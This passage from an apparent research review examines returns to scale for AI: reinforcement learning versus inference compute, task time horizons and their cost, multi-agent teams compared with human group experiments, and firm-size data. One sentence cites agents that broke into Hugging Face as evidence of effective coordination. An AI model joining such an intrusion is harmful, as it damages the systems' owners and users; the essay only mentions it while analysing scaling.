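The two kinds of compute are also not pure substitutes, because RL trains models to use long chains of reasoning. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) compares Anthropic's first reasoning model with the model it was probably trained from. On hard mathematics problems, the reasoning model scored 6 percentage points higher with answers of the same length, and another 28 points higher when it wrote up to 30 times as much. Longer answers accounted for 82% of the total gain, and for 63% and 92% on two other tests. The older model might not have gained those 28 points however much it was allowed to write.

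Ord concluded in October 2025 that the gains RL could deliver for little compute were nearly used up. He estimated that an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much RL. For xAI's Grok 4, which already seemed to use as much compute on RL as on the earlier training, that would require five years of the world's electricity. More inference would still help, but every answer would need the extra compute. Ord has since guessed that the returns to inference also fall once the reasoning outgrows the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The model then works from summaries of its earlier reasoning and loses detail, much like a manager who reads only reports.

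Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but objects that the data are limited. The o1 charts have few points, and OpenAI removed the numbers from their compute axes. The slope also depends on the training method. In one study, a newer RL method improved more than twice as fast with compute as an older one, though at a much smaller scale. If the o1 slope doubled, RL and inference would be equally effective and c would be 1.

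Epoch AI also argues that high inference costs don't last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, which cut the cost to roughly a third even though each token was more expensive. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold per year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. This fall comes mostly from better algorithms and chips. It increases what a company gets for any given budget, but it doesn't show that doubling the budget more than doubles what the company gets.

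### Small gains in reliability

A model's score on short questions may barely improve while the tasks it can finish get much longer. If a model can't recover from errors and gets each step right 99% of the time, it has about a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it has the same chance of finishing a 693-step task, and at 99.99%, a task of about 6,930 steps.

This is the best reply to the scaling paradox, but it is not enough to make returns superlinear. The task length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so cutting errors tenfold makes tasks only ten times longer. If errors per step fell like the reducible error in DeepMind's fit, that would take about three million times as much compute. Returns would be superlinear, with an exponent above 1, only if ten times the compute cut errors more than tenfold. That may be possible on some tasks, because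 a slightly better prediction can turn a wrong step into a right one.

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that was long but deliberately easy. They gave each model a list of five-letter words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total, so the model needed no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best, with 32 billion weights, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer, and the improvement did not seem to diminish with size, although four sizes per family were too few to fit a scaling law. Combining several answers from a smaller model did not give the same benefit.

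Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes among a model's earlier answers and showed that errors cause further errors. Making the model larger did not help. When they asked for many steps in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed within four steps, while its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. If the last two models each have an even chance of success at those lengths, and errors are independent, their accuracies per step are about 99.84% and 99.97%. A single-step test would hardly distinguish them, though GPT-5 can complete nearly five times as many steps.

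These results don't give an exponent for compute, because the models differ in training method and output length as well as size.

### Longer tasks over time

METR's tasks are closer to real work than a series of identical additions is. METR measures each task by the time a human expert needs to complete it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which this chance is 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

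METR's original data showed the best horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the results in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish software tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Progress has not stalled since Ord's warning about RL, though these results cannot show how much of it came from RL.

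The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that different treatments of the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

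A doubling of the horizon may also represent different amounts of improvement at different lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

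METR's trend is a rate per year, so converting it into a return to compute requires choosing what to count as input. Doubling every 3.6 months is about a tenfold increase a year. With the fourfold yearly growth in training compute that Ord used, the exponent is 1.67. If better algorithms also count as input, the yearly growth is twelvefold and the exponent is 0.93. Neither figure is precise, because the input growth rates are from before 2025 and leave out the extra inference and researchers. But counting only chips as input credits them with researchers' discoveries too, which makes returns look superlinear when they may not be.

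### What longer tasks cost

METR also published a chart showing how each model's time horizon grows as more money is spent on a task. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) uses the chart to calculate an hourly cost, which is the price of running the agent on a task divided by the hours an expert would need.

At first, each model's horizon rises faster than spending, so returns are superlinear, perhaps because an agent has to read the instructions and existing code before it can do anything useful. The hourly cost then reaches a minimum, which Ord calls the sweet spot, and after that returns diminish. Ord puts the start of the plateau where the horizon grows only as the 1/10th power of spending, so doubling the budget lengthens the horizon by 7%.

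| Model | Cheaper point | More expensive point |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 an hour at its sweet spot | $13 an hour at the start of its plateau |
| GPT-5 | $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks | $120 an hour for 2-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 an hour at its sweet spot | $350 an hour for 1.5-hour tasks |

For GPT-5, a 45-minute task cost about $10 and a 2-hour task about $240. Tasks 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much, so task length grew roughly as cost to the power 0.3. A human expert cost about $120 an hour at best. At its limit, o3 cost more than a human and still failed half the time.

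Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, so Ord suspects that some of METR's trend comes from heavier spending. Ord warns that the chart covers few models and that METR had only estimated the prices for OpenAI's. Epoch AI adds that Ord looked at each model's cost when it was the best available, and so missed how cheap the same ability soon becomes. The shape of each curve is stronger evidence than the comparison between models because it doesn't depend on accurate relative prices. Returns are superlinear only for a short stretch, beyond which a company does better to train another model, or to divide its budget among several agents, than to keep spending on one agent.

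### From performance to value

All of these experiments measure only performance. Each attempt to estimate the value of a lower loss, or of completing a longer task, relies on an assumption that largely determines the answer.

Sinha and colleagues point out that employers usually pay people for their time, so the value of an agent might be proportional to the length of task it can finish. One 10-hour task would then be worth the same as ten 1-hour tasks. The longer task may be worth more if the shorter ones don't add up to it, or less if a manager could easily have split it.

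Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, compares the cost of each successful result instead. Human costs rise in proportion to a task's length, but an agent with a constant risk of failure needs more attempts as tasks get longer, so its costs rise exponentially. If an agent has an eight-hour horizon and costs $5 per hour of human work attempted, and a person costs $100 an hour, the agent is cheaper for tasks of up to about 35 hours. Cutting the agent's price tenfold extends that to 61 hours, but doubling its horizon at the old price extends it to 69. On this view, reliability is worth far more than cheap computing. The calculation assumes that somebody can spot a failure for free and try again, which is reasonable for a program with good tests but not for surgery.

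Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, fitted their own scaling laws, which relate a model's accuracy to its size, its training data and the number of training steps, and connected them to wages. To convert accuracy into labour, they assumed that a worker's time is proportional to the uncertainty the AI leaves. For example, it takes four yes-or-no questions to settle on one of 16 equally likely diagnoses. If an AI narrows the 16 to 4, only two questions remain, so it has removed half the uncertainty and half the work.

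Accuracy gets more expensive as it approaches 100%, so firms often do best to automate only part of a task. Suppose a hospital spends $1 million a year on interpreting scans, including $600,000 for looking at the images. An AI that does 70% of the looking saves $420,000, and one that does 95% saves $570,000. If the better AI costs $400,000 more, the hospital should choose the worse one, because the better one saves only another $150,000. If ten such hospitals share the extra cost, each pays only $40,000 more, and they should all choose the better one.

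Li and colleagues applied their model to 420 visual tasks, using a survey of 3,778 experts to estimate how accurately each task must be done. Single firms could profitably automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, mostly by automating tasks in part. The share rises sharply if one AI serves the whole economy, which is an economy of scale from sharing a fixed cost. Li and colleagues count only saved wages as value and hold the amount of work constant, so in their model an AI can never be worth more than the labour it replaces. The model therefore cannot show superlinear returns from new products or better-than-human work.

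Hao and Merrill study the developer's revenue. They assume that each customer will pay for a model only if it is good enough for that customer's purposes, and that the highest price rises at most in proportion to quality. In their analysis, quality grows as roughly the 0.15th power of training compute. A monopolist's revenue before costs then grows at best as the square of quality, or about the 0.3rd power of training compute, so ten times the compute at most doubles revenue. Superlinear revenue would require the price to rise faster than the 3.3rd power of quality, which their assumption about price rules out. Even with these diminishing returns, they find that the large sums now spent on training could be profitable if the price rises as about the 0.77th power of quality.

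Neither model allows for many customers having nearly the same minimum standard. If they do, a small improvement could be worth very little or a great deal, depending on whether it reaches that standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks, including the top two on its capabilities index, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. METR's November update also included tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. If models fall just short on such work, the next increase in compute could be worth much more than the last, but researchers mostly extrapolate from tests whose answers a computer can check.

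METR (2026), in a July note on metrics, calls money a more natural measure than time for comparing humans and agents on the same scale. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) takes the simpler step of measuring how much of a researcher's time a better model saves. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This implies an exponent of 0.26 if Fable 5 took ten times as much compute to build and run as Opus 4.6, or 1.45 if it took one and a half times as much.

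## Experiments that add members to human groups and AI teams

A company can also use extra computing power to run more copies of a model, instead of training a better model or letting it reason for longer. The return depends on how much each new copy adds to what the others already do. For more than a century, psychologists have measured how much each added person contributes to a group, and researchers now fit curves to the same relationship in teams of AI agents.

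### Pulling ropes and shouting

The French agricultural engineer Maximilien Ringelmann had men pull a rope alone and in groups, and published the results in 1913. In the figures usually quoted, each man pulled with 93% of his solo force in a pair, 85% in a group of three and 49% in a group of eight. Eight men together therefore pulled about as hard as 3.9 men separately, a scaling exponent of 0.66. Seven men pulled at 56% each, which gives the same total, so adding an eighth man did not increase the force.

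Psychologists call this decline the Ringelmann effect, and it has two possible causes. The men may have pulled at slightly different moments or in different directions, which wastes force, or each may have pulled less hard because others were pulling too. Ringelmann mostly blamed poor coordination, but measurements of real groups can't show how much of the loss comes from each cause.

In 1974 the psychologist Alan Ingham and colleagues separated the effects of lost effort and poor coordination when groups pull a rope. In real groups, the force per person fell to 91% of solo force for pairs and 82% for threes, then levelled off at about 78% for sixes. They then blindfolded a volunteer at the front of the rope and placed assistants behind who only pretended to pull, so any loss had to come from the volunteer's own effort. Volunteers pulled at 90% of their solo force when they thought one other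 person was pulling, and at about 85% when they thought there were more. Reduced effort therefore accounted for most of the loss in the real groups.

Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, found larger losses when they asked students to clap and shout as loudly as they could. Each student made 71% as much noise in a pair as alone, 51% in a group of four, and 40% in a group of six. In a second experiment, the students shouted while wearing blindfolds and headphones that played loud noise, so they couldn't tell whether anyone else was shouting.

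| Noise per person, compared with shouting alone | Pairs | Groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| Shouting alone but believing others were shouting too | 82% | 74% |
| Shouting in a real group | 66% | 36% |

The top row shows the loss from reduced effort, which Latané and colleagues named social loafing. This loss levelled off quickly, as the noise fell only from 82% to 74% when people believed they had five companions instead of one. The rest of the loss came from poor coordination, because people peaked at different moments and their sound waves partly cancelled out. The coordination loss kept growing with group size. Real pairs made 80% of the noise their effort should have produced, and real groups of six made only 49%.

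Lost coordination could clearly apply to AI, but it is less clear that loafing would. People loaf because effort is unpleasant and nobody can see who is making it, and later experiments found that they loaf much less when someone measures each person's contribution. A copy of a model doesn't get tired, although training could still teach it to do as little as it can get away with. If AI teams behave like the groups in the shouting experiment, removing loafing would help, but they would still lose output to poor coordination, and that loss would grow with team size. The rope experiment is more encouraging, because those groups lost little force to poor coordination.

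Pulling and shouting also give people no way to make each other more productive, so neither could have produced an exponent above 1. In *An experimental study of team size and performance on a complex task*, Andrew Mao and colleagues (2016) used a job in which people could help each other. They had 47 online teams of 1 to 32 people map reports from a disaster. People in teams worked less hard than people on their own and chose easier parts of the job, but they collaborated more as the teams grew. The largest teams did better than the same number of people working independently, but this doesn't show that returns were superlinear. People working separately will map many of the same reports, so a team of 32 can beat their pooled result and still produce less than 32 times as much as one person.

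### How many members a team of copies really has

Thirty people who read the same newspaper may offer less information about an election than five who read different ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, apply this idea to AI teams. A team's effective size is the number of independent members who would supply as much information as the team does. Survey statisticians calculate it as

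effective size = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ),

where N is the number of members and ρ is the correlation between any two members' answers. If ρ is 0, everybody counts in full, and if ρ is 1, the whole team counts as one member. If ρ is 0.2, ten members count as 3.6, and no team counts as more than five, however large it is.

The correlation may itself change as a team grows, so Bertalanič and Fortuna set ρ = c × N^(−β). The share of the team that counts is then

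R(N) = 1 / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β)).

This c is unrelated to the c in Epoch AI's derivation, which measures how well inference compute can replace training compute. The value of β determines how effective size grows in large teams. If β is 0, effective size never exceeds 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, effective size keeps growing, roughly as N^β. If β is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to team size.

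Bertalanič and Fortuna gave teams of up to 30 agents three sets of questions: 1,017 math word problems, 724 multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics and accounting, and 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. Each agent answered alone, then revised its answer twice. In debating teams, the agents read one another's answers before revising. In other teams, each agent saw only its own previous answer, or other agents' answers to different questions.

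The table shows the formula's results for the word problems, using values fitted to a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family and to a mixed team. The last column goes far beyond the sizes that Bertalanič and Fortuna tested.

| Team | c | β | Effective size, 10 agents | 30 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies debating | 0.57 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.75 |
| Copies revising alone | 0.34 | 0.25 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 16 |
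| Three different models debating | 0.35 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.9 |

For 30 debating copies, the divisor is 1 + 0.57 × 29, or about 17.5, which leaves about 1.7 effective members. For 30 copies revising alone, the divisor is 1 + 0.34 × 29 × 30^(−0.25), or about 5.2, which leaves about 5.8 effective members. Reading one another's answers therefore removed most of the variety in the team. The measured correlation on these problems was 0.51 before the debate and 0.78 after it.

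The debaters did learn from each other, in that more of them switched from wrong answers to right ones than the other way round, but they would have improved anyway. On the word problems, agents started with about 10% of answers right. Revising alone raised this by 18.2 percentage points, and debating raised it by 16.4. Agents that read irrelevant answers showed as much variety as those that read only their own. The improvement seems to have come from a second look at the problem, and debate used 10 to 45 times as many input tokens per effective member.

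Limiting who talks to whom doesn't help much either. Bertalanič and Fortuna predicted that agreement would depend on the total number of other agents' answers each agent reads, and their results roughly match this prediction. In teams of ten, agreement ended up between 0.66 and 0.69 whether agents read two others' answers in each of six rounds or four others' answers in each of three.

Only mixing different models raised the limit. On the word problems, teams split equally between Qwen, Meta's Llama and Mistral's Ministral had a c of 0.35 instead of 0.57, because different models make different mistakes. The limit rose only from about 1.8 effective members to 2.9 and did not disappear, because β stayed near 0, although Bertalanič and Fortuna call this an escape from the ceiling.

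Correlation between agents limits what a team can gain by voting. Suppose each agent gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time. By the approximation that Bertalanič and Fortuna use, a majority vote among 30 independent agents would be right about 87% of the time. If correlation makes the 30 agents equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones, the vote would be right about 61% of the time.

A team with a low effective size can still perform well, because the figures in the table measure how many different answers a team gives, whether right or wrong. A team whose members all reach the correct answer has an effective size of 1. One reasoning model got 87.2% of the multiple-choice questions right on its own, and five debating copies of it had an effective size of 1.02. Thirty copies revising alone had an effective size of six partly because they gave a variety of wrong answers. Bertalanič and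 Fortuna also measured whether agents were right or wrong on the same problems, and those teams had a ceiling too.

Most of the models were small, with 7 to 32 billion weights. The larger Qwen model and a commercial Gemini model both had lower ceilings than the smaller Qwen model, so better models may not raise the ceiling. Curves fitted to teams of two, three and five predicted the results for larger teams well, with average errors of 5 to 12%. But the formula can't detect superlinear returns, because with a positive c, R(N) never exceeds 1, so 30 agents can never count as more than 30.

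### Facts that only one agent knows

Copies in a debate all see the same question, so they have little information to exchange. In a company, workers have different information, and Dai expected copies with shared goals to pass on their information because they would have no reason to withhold it.

*Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes a similar test by Anthropic. Four agents had to choose between options. The evidence they all shared pointed to a wrong choice, and only some of them, or only one, had the facts that pointed to the right one. After discussion, teams from most model families chose correctly in only 17 to 36% of runs. A single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time.

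People fail at this exercise too, by discussing what everyone already knows. The agents' failure is more striking because it can happen without a conflict of interest. To succeed, someone has to insist on a fact only they know when the others seem to agree on a different answer, and the others have to believe it. The agents' failure supports the reader who told Dai that shared goals would not remove information problems. However, teams of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, so the other models' failure is not a fixed property of AI teams. Azhar and Warren say nobody knows why the Mythos 5 teams did better.

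### The same budget in different hands

A team has more to do when the work splits into parts than when it answers the same question thirty times. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked without contact and pooled their results. In the second, a coordinator handed out the work and checked it. In the third, the agents talked directly to one another. The fourth combined a coordinator with direct talk. The latest version of the study covers 260 configurations of models, tasks and teams, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

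| Task | Best or worst result for a team, compared with one agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis that splits into parts | 80.8% better, with a coordinator |
| Searching the web | 9.2% better, with direct talk |
| Planning in which each step depends on the last | 39 to 70% worse, depending on the kind of team |

If a single agent succeeded on 35% of tasks, a gain of 80.8% would raise the success rate to 63% and a loss of 70% would lower it to about 11%. An earlier version of *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), with 180 configurations, reported the same pattern, in which teams helped with work that could run in parallel and hurt when the steps had to happen in order.

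Extra agents also tended to make results worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. These tasks left less room for improvement, but the agents still used tokens to coordinate. If this threshold holds for newer models, teams will become less useful on any given task as the models improve, and companies will need them mainly for harder work.

Agents that worked without contact with each other amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, because nobody caught mistakes before they reached the final result. A coordinator reduced this to 4.4. Williamson's critics, Marris and Mueller, had argued that monitoring could correct the errors that build up in a hierarchy. In these teams, monitoring corrected many errors but far from all.

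Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these results, but it explains only about 37% of the variation in performance (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). It is better at ranking the designs, and correctly predicted the best one for 87% of configurations not used to fit it. The 45% threshold comes from this model, so it is a rule of thumb that a company could use to decide what to try first, but not to predict how well a team will do.

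Every design had the same computing budget, which is the study's most important limitation as evidence on returns to scale. In a team of four, each agent had about a quarter of the budget, and messages between agents used up some of that. Kim and colleagues think this is why teams did badly on jobs with many tools, as each agent had too few tokens left to use them properly. The study therefore compares ways to organise the same inputs. It can't give a scaling exponent, because that would require increasing the total inputs.

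Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela ran a similar comparison on questions that need several steps of reasoning. According to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, they tested four models against five team designs. With equal budgets, the single agent almost always did at least as well as the best team. Tran and Kiela add that this holds only if the agent can keep track of everything it has read, which models struggle to do as their reasoning gets longer. A team may therefore be worthwhile when a job is too large for one agent's context, even if it would be wasteful on a smaller one.

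### Why tokens per agent are not output

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, such as a shop, a library system and a tool for booking cinema tickets. They varied the number of agents and kept the tasks, model and roles the same. As teams grew, the number of tokens per agent fell, then rose. It was lowest near eight agents for seven of the applications, and at six for the other.

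Suppose planning an application takes 64,000 tokens however many agents build it, each agent uses another 10,000, and coordinating n agents takes n² × 1,000. A team of eight then uses the fewest tokens per agent, but it may not be the best size, because this measures token use rather than output.

| Agents | Total tokens | Tokens per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| 4 | 120,000 | 30,000 |
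| 8 | 208,000 | 26,000 |
| 16 | 480,000 | 30,000 |

The team of eight uses the fewest tokens per agent, mostly because its members share the tokens spent on planning. But if all four teams build the same application, one agent uses about a third as many tokens as eight do. The larger team is worth the extra tokens only if its application is better or ready sooner, and tokens per agent measures neither quality nor speed. In the real experiment, too, total tokens rose with every increase in team size. The rise in tokens per agent beyond eight agents does suggest that coordination overhead was growing faster than the team.

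Wu and colleagues measured quality separately, in a test of their own design, which is based on the small specialist teams that Brooks recommended. A coordinator gives work to specialists, who mostly report back to it instead of talking to one another. The system completed 84% of the required features on average, against 51% for MetaGPT, an older multi-agent system, but used about four times as many tokens. In a comparison with Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, it completed 85.7% of the features and Claude Code completed 82.0%. It used about the same number of tokens as Claude Code but took a third longer. None of these comparisons varied the size of the team, so they again concern how it is organised.

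### More agents or longer reasoning

Teams often beat single agents in demonstrations because they use more tokens. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* describes a test in which Claude Research, a multi-agent system from Anthropic, scored 90.2% higher than a single Claude Opus 4 on Anthropic's own research questions while using 3.75 times as many tokens. If the score counts as output, output scaled with tokens to the power of about 0.49.

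A team's result should be compared with what one agent could have done with those extra tokens. *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026) quotes a post by Toby Ord that makes this comparison. Ord treats a swarm, a large group of agents working in parallel, as another way to spend inference compute. A swarm of four needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each member used half as many as the single agent, so the swarm could in theory finish in half the time. Ord concludes that the main reason to use a swarm is speed.

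More generally, Ord finds that using ten times as many agents helps only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. If N agents are equivalent to one agent with N^λ times the tokens, λ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. The result for the swarm of four fits the lower end, since 4^0.5 is 2. The shortfall grows with the number of agents. A hundred agents are equivalent to one agent with 10 to 25 times as many tokens, and a million would be equivalent to one with roughly 1,000 to 16,000 times as many.

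This λ is not the scaling exponent for output, because a single agent already has diminishing returns to spending. Judging by Ord's earlier figures, the length of task GPT-5 could finish grew as spending to the power of about 0.3. If both results held for the same agents, task length would grow as the number of agents to the power of 0.15 to 0.21. A team ten times larger could then finish tasks that were only about 40 to 60% longer.

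Ord takes this λ to be the same as the one economists call the "stepping on toes" parameter in the equation for research progress. With φ at 0.5, Ord's range puts r between 1 and 1.4, at or above the threshold for accelerating progress. A swarm can therefore be quite wasteful and still sustain accelerating research, if λ stays the same in much larger swarms and research has no other bottleneck. Ord had hoped for a lower λ, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

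Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that swarms of agents will bring dramatic increases in capability. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects returns to improve as developers learn to make agents coordinate, and cites the agents that broke into Hugging Face as a group that achieved more than its members would have separately. The attack shows that agents can divide up work effectively, but it doesn't show that their returns were superlinear, because there is no comparison with the same number of agents working separately.

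The structure of a job can also limit the gain from adding agents, even when the agents could still find more ways to cooperate. Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, simulates swarms on jobs in which each step can start only when the steps it builds on are finished. If such a job has 100 hours of work and its longest chain of steps takes 20 hours, five agents could be enough to reach the 20-hour minimum, and a thousand would be no faster.

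Chai rates each run both by the share of steps finished and by the highest score of any finished step, and these can give very different returns. Suppose each step is one attempt at a better design, and the scores follow a bell curve. The best of 10 attempts will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 100 about 2.5, so finishing ten times as many steps increases that margin by only about two thirds. The number of finished steps matters to a company that sells every piece of work, while the best score matters to one that wants a single drug or proof.

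Chen Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, tested much larger teams, of more than 1,000 agents. They found that the quality of a team's work follows a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens. On the steep part, doubling a team could more than double its gain in quality, so an experiment that stopped there might seem to show superlinear returns, but a thousand agents were well into the flat part. This pattern may not be general, since Kim and colleagues cite other work that found no universal pattern, and logistic curves fitted to Bertalanič and Fortuna's small teams predicted the results of their larger ones with an average error of 73%.

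### Human curves, AI curves and a better test

Bertalanič and Fortuna also fitted a simple power law to the human experiments. The exponents below are their estimates, except those for rope-pulling and for copies revising alone, which compare the largest group with a single member.

| Group | Largest size | Output | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pulling a rope | 8 | Force | 0.66 |
| People shouting | 6 | Sound pressure | 0.49 |
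| People mapping a disaster | 32 | Mapping work | 0.90 |
| Copies debating word problems | 30 | Different answers | 0.13 |
| Copies debating multiple-choice questions | 30 | Different answers | 0.01 |
| Copies revising word problems alone | 30 | Different answers | 0.51 |

Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that debating agents lose far more efficiency than people pulling a rope. The comparison is unfair to the agents. The force of thirty people pulling in the same direction adds up to a perfect result, but thirty agents that all give the same correct answer count as one. A human jury would be a better comparison than a rope team.

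Still, AI teams clearly have some of the same losses as human groups. Coordination uses tokens as it uses people's time, and facts known to only one member often don't influence the decision. Loafing, which explained most of the loss in Ingham's rope teams, has no obvious counterpart in these experiments. The AI teams' errors are correlated instead. People who talk to each other also come to agree, but they start out more different. On the multiple-choice questions, the copies' answers had a correlation of about 0.97 before they communicated. A manager can reduce loafing by measuring each person's work, but supervision won't make a copy notice a mistake that all the copies make.

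None of these AI experiments could have found superlinear returns, even if they exist. Most score a team by the percentage of tasks it gets right, which can't exceed 100%. If one agent gets 60% right, a team of thirty that gets every task right raises output by a factor of only 1.67, which is an exponent of 0.15. A team of thirty could have an exponent above 1 only if a single agent scored below 3.3%.

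A better test would need an output without a ceiling, such as the number of confirmed faults that agents find in software, counting each fault once. The amount of software would also have to grow with the number of agents and their tokens. Otherwise the added agents would be searching the same software, like extra boats fishing the North Sea, and the test would measure marginal returns instead of returns to scale. Trammell's proposal has this limitation because it gives larger and larger teams the same problem. It would show when extra agents stop helping, which is what matters for a single research problem, but it could miss superlinear returns in an organisation whose work grows with it.

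Researchers could then compare three ways of using the same resources. In the first, the agents share every trick they discover, as in Patel's firm. In the second, the same number of agents work on separate parts of the software without contact, which should give an exponent of about 1. In the third, one agent does all the work. If sharing raised the exponent above 1 and separate work did not, the gain would come from the agents making each other more productive rather than from an easier set of faults.

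The teams would also have to be very large. Imas and colleagues used an exponent of 1.05 for a firm that never stops gaining from size. With that exponent, a team ten times larger produces only 12% more per agent, and ordinary variation between runs could easily hide that gain. The 41% gain from a team a thousand times larger should be much easier to see.

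## Historical data on firms, bureaucracies, software projects and cities

The largest human team in the experiments had 32 members, while firms range from one worker to more than a million. Records of real organisations can help show whether there is a limit on size, or only difficulties that better ways of organising keep reducing. These records are weaker evidence in one respect, because nobody assigned the organisations their sizes.

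### Constant returns and giant firms

In *Returns to Scale in U.S. Production*, Basu and Fernald (1997) compared how fast output and inputs grew in broad industries and found that a typical American industry has roughly constant returns to scale. In a 1995 draft of the paper, only makers of durable goods, such as cars and machinery, showed any sign of increasing returns.

The economist Robert Hall had found increasing returns in American manufacturing. Basu and Fernald (1993), in *Constant Returns and Small Markups in U.S. Manufacturing*, traced this result to his use of value added (output minus materials) to measure output. Suppose timber makes up half of a furniture maker's costs, and its true exponent is 1.1. To make 1.1% more chairs, the firm needs 1.1% more timber but only 0.9% more labour and machinery. Leaving out the timber raises the measured exponent to 1.1/0.9, or 1.22. If firms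 charge well above cost, value added is also misleading for other reasons.

Estimates of returns to scale also rise when economists combine data from different industries. Suppose two industries both have constant returns, but a dollar of inputs produces goods worth $2 in one and $1 in the other. With $100 of inputs each, they produce $300 between them. In a boom, the first industry adds $20 of inputs. Total inputs rise by 10% and total output by 13%, which looks like an exponent of 1.31 although neither industry has increasing returns.

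These estimates are weak evidence about the size of firms, because an industry can grow without any of its firms growing. Later studies used data on individual firms. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimated that returns to scale among listed American firms rose from just above 1 in 1980 to about 1.08 in 2016. It measured output by sales, so higher prices could account for some of the rise. *Scalable versus Productive Technologies* (Hubmer et al., 2024) found that larger firms tend to have higher returns to scale than smaller ones in the same industry.

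All these figures are close to 1, yet some firms are enormous. Axtell (2001), in *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed*, found that the number of firms above a given size is inversely proportional to that size. The data covered about 5.5 million firms in 1997, according to Science News. If all of them had at least one worker, about 550,000 would have at least ten, 5,500 at least a thousand, and 55 at least a hundred thousand. Under this pattern, firms with 10 to 100 workers employ about as many people in total as firms with 10,000 to 100,000, so no one size stands out as the best. *Heavy Tailed, but not Zipf*, however, finds that other curves fit the sizes of American firms better, even among the largest.

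Giant firms can exist under constant returns to scale, because constant returns don't determine how large a firm will be. If a large firm's costs per unit are the same as a small firm's, luck alone can produce giants. Suppose 1,024 firms start with 100 workers each, and every year each firm has an even chance of growing by half or shrinking by a third. After ten years, about one firm will have grown every year and will have nearly 5,800 workers, and about one will have shrunk every year and will have fewer than two. A good idea can also produce a giant. A retailer with a better way of managing its stock can use it as easily in its thousandth shop as in its tenth, and will keep opening shops even if each one costs the same to run.

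An exponent only slightly above 1 can also matter a great deal. With an exponent of 1.02, a firm a thousand times larger than its rival gets about 15% more output from each unit of input. Few grocers could survive against a competitor with that advantage. Most studies, however, are too imprecise to distinguish an exponent of 1.02 from 1.

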